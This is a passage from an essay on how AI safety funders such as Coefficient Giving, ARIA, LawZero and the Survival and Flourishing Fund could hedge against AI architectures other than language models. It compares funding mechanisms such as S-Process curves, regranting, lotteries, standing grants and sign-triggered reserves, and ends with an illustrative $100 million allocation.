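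Coefficient Giving has plenty of money to prepare for a change of architecture. It committed $168 million to technical safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*'s estimate for 2025 is higher, at $400 million, possibly because it counts different grants. Coefficient Giving says that most of its AI teams hedge across different timelines, but does not mention hedging across architectures.

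### Programmes built on a different technical bet

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) launched the £59 million Safeguarded AI programme in 2024. The programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical safety guarantees. ARIA hoped this would help persuade governments and companies to release powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks the AI's actions.

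The plan included £18 million for teams that would train specialised AI systems to use the programme's mathematical tools. ARIA cancelled that part shortly before applications closed. Its *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that the last four or five leading models had all been more capable than expected, so general models would probably soon acquire the necessary skills anyway. David Dalrymple, the programme's director at the time, already thought it more likely than not that no team would be good enough to select. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* adds that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

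ARIA moved the £18 million into tools for writing and checking proofs, which depend much less on architecture. An AI system writes a program along with a proof that the program meets a specification, and a small, trusted checker verifies the proof. The checker works the same way whether a transformer or a brain-like learner wrote them. MIRI wanted proofs about the AI system itself, which are much harder to obtain and which researchers would probably have to redo for each architecture.

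People still have to write the right specification. Ammann acknowledges that as checking improves, trust depends more on the specifications and the assumptions around them. ARIA's leading idea for a demonstration is a verified firewall for connections used by power grids and water systems. A firewall rule such as "block every connection that is not on this list" is far easier to specify than "never manipulate anyone".

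LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, is betting on a different kind of AI system, called Scientist AI, which is meant to understand and explain the world without pursuing goals of its own. One intended use is as a guardrail for AI agents. SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025) explains that the system would estimate the probability that an agent's action is harmful and block the action if that probability is too high.

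LawZero started with 15 staff and $30 million, which Bengio expected to last about 18 months. It had raised more than $35 million by August 2025 and later won a grant from the Alignment Project. LawZero (2026) also announced a gift of computing resources from NVIDIA.

LawZero's approach differs from that of the leading companies, but perhaps not enough to protect against a change of architecture. In the project that the UK AI Security Institute is funding, one component proposes hypotheses, another checks them, and the two communicate in ordinary language. If systems that learn without text replaced language models, LawZero might have to redesign much of the project. It is a better hedge against the failure of current training methods.

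A funder that backs its own technical bet competes with companies that spend far more. Companies overtook ARIA's specialised models before the main work on them had begun. ARIA could stop early and free the money because it lets programme directors change course. A funder that makes such bets needs someone with the authority to end them.

### Money in several people's hands

A committee that ranks proposals by average score tends to drop those that divide opinion. Suppose ten judges score two projects on a ten-point scale. All ten give the first project a 6. Two give the second a 10 and the other eight give it a 3, for an average of 4.4. The committee chooses the first project, but if each judge controlled a tenth of the money, the two who favored the second could give it a fifth of the total.

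The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organises grants for Jaan Tallinn and sometimes other donors, has built its S-Process on this principle. For every applicant, each judge, or "recommender", draws a curve that shows how useful further money would be. Recommenders discuss the applicants and adjust their curves. Tallinn draws similar curves for how much he wants to rely on each recommender. Software turns these curves into proposed grants, which Tallinn can adjust.

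Twelve recommenders in three tracks took part in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 S-Process. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists grants worth $34.33 million and shows how much each track contributed. PIBBSS, a fellowship that draws on biology and the social sciences, got $12,000 from the Main Track and $1,002,000 from the Freedom Track. MIRI got $46,000 from the Main Track and $1,561,000 from the Freedom Track. A recommender simulated by the software to hold the average of everyone's views gave neither organisation anything.

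The MIRI example is weaker than it looks, because two of the six Main Track recommenders, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, came from MIRI and presumably did not judge it. The simulated recommender may also have given nothing because the Freedom Track had already covered the most urgent needs. But the gap for PIBBSS is so large that the two groups almost certainly disagreed about it.

The same round supported several small efforts in agent foundations and related theory. The Agent Foundations Field Network, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory, and programmes led by Sam Eisenstat, John Wentworth, David Lorell and James Payor together received about $1.7 million, or 5 percent of the round's total. This is good evidence that the process keeps unfashionable work going.

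The curves do not always reflect what recommenders believe. *SFF is very suboptimal*, a critique by a participant, describes an experienced recommender whose curves implied that no applicant could make good use of more than $1.7 million. The recommender changed them after the participant objected. Twelve recommenders chosen for one donor may also know the same people and share the same blind spots.

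Lightcone Commons now offers a version of the S-Process to many funders. Evaluators can recommend any organisation, even one that has not applied, and earn 2 percent of the money that funders allocate through them. Funders can read almost all the evaluations before they commit any money. This makes information cascades less likely, but it could also make funders' opinions more alike. If evaluators recorded their first scores before reading anyone else's, funders would get both independent judgements and the benefit of discussion.

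A simpler method is regranting, in which a funder gives several people their own budgets and lets them decide what to fund. Manifund, which uses this method, made 234 grants worth about $6 million in 2025, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. The average was about $26,000, compared with roughly $1.8 million for the Coefficient Giving grants in the same table. Small grants let regrantors back a person with an odd idea, but they can't pay for a laboratory. If all the regrantors come from the same few organisations, their opinions will vary less than the number of budgets suggests.

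### Lotteries among sound proposals

Reviewers can usually recognise a bad proposal, but they are less reliable at ranking good ones. A funder can therefore ask them only whether each proposal is sound, then choose randomly among those that are. The Health Research Council of New Zealand began doing this in 2013 with its Explorer Grants, worth NZ$150,000 each, for unconventional health research. In a later survey by Mengyao Liu and colleagues, 63 percent of applicants accepted a lottery for these grants, but only 40 percent accepted one for other grants.

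The British Academy began a trial of a similar lottery for small grants in 2022 and reported that awards went to researchers from a wider range of institutions and ethnic backgrounds. This suggests that a lottery can change who gets funded, but it is weaker evidence that it can change which research methods get funded, since researchers from different backgrounds may use the same ones.

A lottery in the Alignment Project would have drawn 60 winners from the 101 shortlisted proposals. If ten of the 101 had assumed an unfashionable architecture, about six of them would have won on average, whatever the reviewers thought of it. But a lottery can't select proposals that nobody submits, so if only one of the 101 had dealt with another architecture, the funder would have made at most one such grant.

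A lottery can also waste good judgement when reviewers can tell which sound proposals are best. It makes the most sense for small grants and new ideas, where reviewers have little evidence to judge by. It may also save time, because applicants need only show that their proposal is sound. If 300 applicants each spend a day applying for a one-year fellowship, they use more research time than the fellowship funds (Bak-Coleman, 2026, *Oh Laude-y!*).

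### Small standing grants

CIFAR's support for Hinton's group shows that a small, long-term grant can help an unpopular approach when its next steps are inexpensive. A safety funder could do the same by giving a few groups about $200,000 a year each for at least five years. Funding ten groups would cost $2 million a year, about 0.2 percent of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026.

The closest current programmes do only part of this. The Survival and Flourishing Fund pays for minority research, but recipients must compete again in later rounds. The Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* typically offers grants of $30,000 to $100,000 for work on locally owned computing, coordination between people and AI systems, and AI-driven science. The science part includes whole brain emulation, which makes the programme one of the few calls to name another route to AI. However,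 it presents emulation as scientific work that a good transition to AI would make possible, not as a future system whose safety needs study. It also prioritises projects that can reach concrete milestones within one to three years.

Coefficient Giving has made a far larger commitment to rigorous research by approving $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. That is sixteen times CIFAR's ten-year budget for Hinton's programme. Resolution could be a better hedge than dozens of small grants if it produces theory that applies to many architectures, but if it concentrates on current models, it will add to the existing bet on them.

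Standing grants can prolong work on bad ideas, because a group can always say that it needs more time. The best researchers might also do more good elsewhere, an objection that Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research makes to mechanistic interpretability in a discussion on *Dan Braun's Shortform* (2026), though he is glad that people pursued the Alignment Research Center's ambitious theory. A funder could limit these problems by keeping the groups small and asking at each renewal whether they have solved a problem that they could not solve before. If the funder compared their results with those of language models instead, it would usually end the grants, which exist to support approaches that are behind.

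### Reserves tied to technical signs

A reserve is useful only if the funder knows when to spend it. Naming the signs in advance makes it harder to explain them away later, or to spend the money on something more exciting. Suitable signs might be:

- A leading company releases a main model that does most of its reasoning without text.
- A widely used model changes its own weights as it works for customers.
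- A system that did not learn mainly from text matches the best language models on a broad range of office or research tasks.

No large safety funder appears to have a reserve of this kind. ARIA came close when it moved £18 million in response to a trend in measured capabilities, but it had not decided beforehand what would trigger the change. Staged funding is a related idea. Bak-Coleman describes the Laude Institute's Moonshots programme, which gives eight teams $250,000 each and six months to develop their projects and compete for a $10 million round. He objects that this runs science like a start-up accelerator and favours topics that industry likes. The programme also works against hedging, because it supports fewer teams as the grants grow.

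Signs of a new architecture could come too late, because companies keep some of their strongest models private. A funder would need contacts inside companies or agreements to be warned early. It should also keep its reserve out of AI shares, which could crash just when the architecture changes.

A funder can release money faster than researchers can develop expertise. Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for an institute led by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after the first conversation. But a funder that releases money for the safety of brain-like learners will achieve little that year if only three people understand these systems. Standing grants make a reserve more valuable because they maintain groups that can grow quickly and train others.

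### An illustrative $100 million fund

The following allocation is an illustration, not a recommendation. An imaginary fund will spend $100 million over five years, and its managers think there is an 80 percent chance that descendants of language models will remain the most important AI systems. In this example, 10 percent of specialised work is useful for the other architecture, general safeguards are 70 percent as useful as specialised work under either architecture, and reserved money keeps 60 percent of its usefulness.

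| Use | $ million | How the fund chooses | Useful work if language models prevail | Useful work if another architecture prevails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methods for language-model agents | 70 | expert review for 60, a broad call with a lottery for 10 | 70 | 7 |
| Safeguards for any architecture, such as proof checking and limits on access | 12 | a programme director who can stop projects early | 8.4 | 8.4 |
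| Standing grants of $200,000 a year to eight groups | 8 | four independent grantmakers, who choose two groups each | 0.8 | 8 |
| Reserve | 10 | released when a named sign appears, or after three years for the most urgent work | 6 | 6 |
| Total | 100 | | 85.2 | 29.4 |

Spending the whole budget on methods for language-model agents would produce 100 units of useful work if language models prevail and 10 if they do not. If value grows with the logarithm of useful work, the allocation in the table is as good as spending everything on those methods with a budget 9 percent larger. This advantage disappears if the chance that language models prevail is above about 87 percent. If value grows with the square root of useful work, the allocation is worse than spending everything on those methods, and the loss is equivalent to a 4 percent budget cut.

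On these assumptions, the money for standing grants would be better spent on general safeguards. The table still includes standing grants because the reserve would be worth much less without groups ready to use it, and because good proposals for general safeguards would eventually run out.

The table also assumes that other funders divide their money in much the same way. If they spend almost all of it on methods that work only for language models, a fund of this size should move most of its $70 million into the other three uses, as fast as it can find groups that can spend it well.
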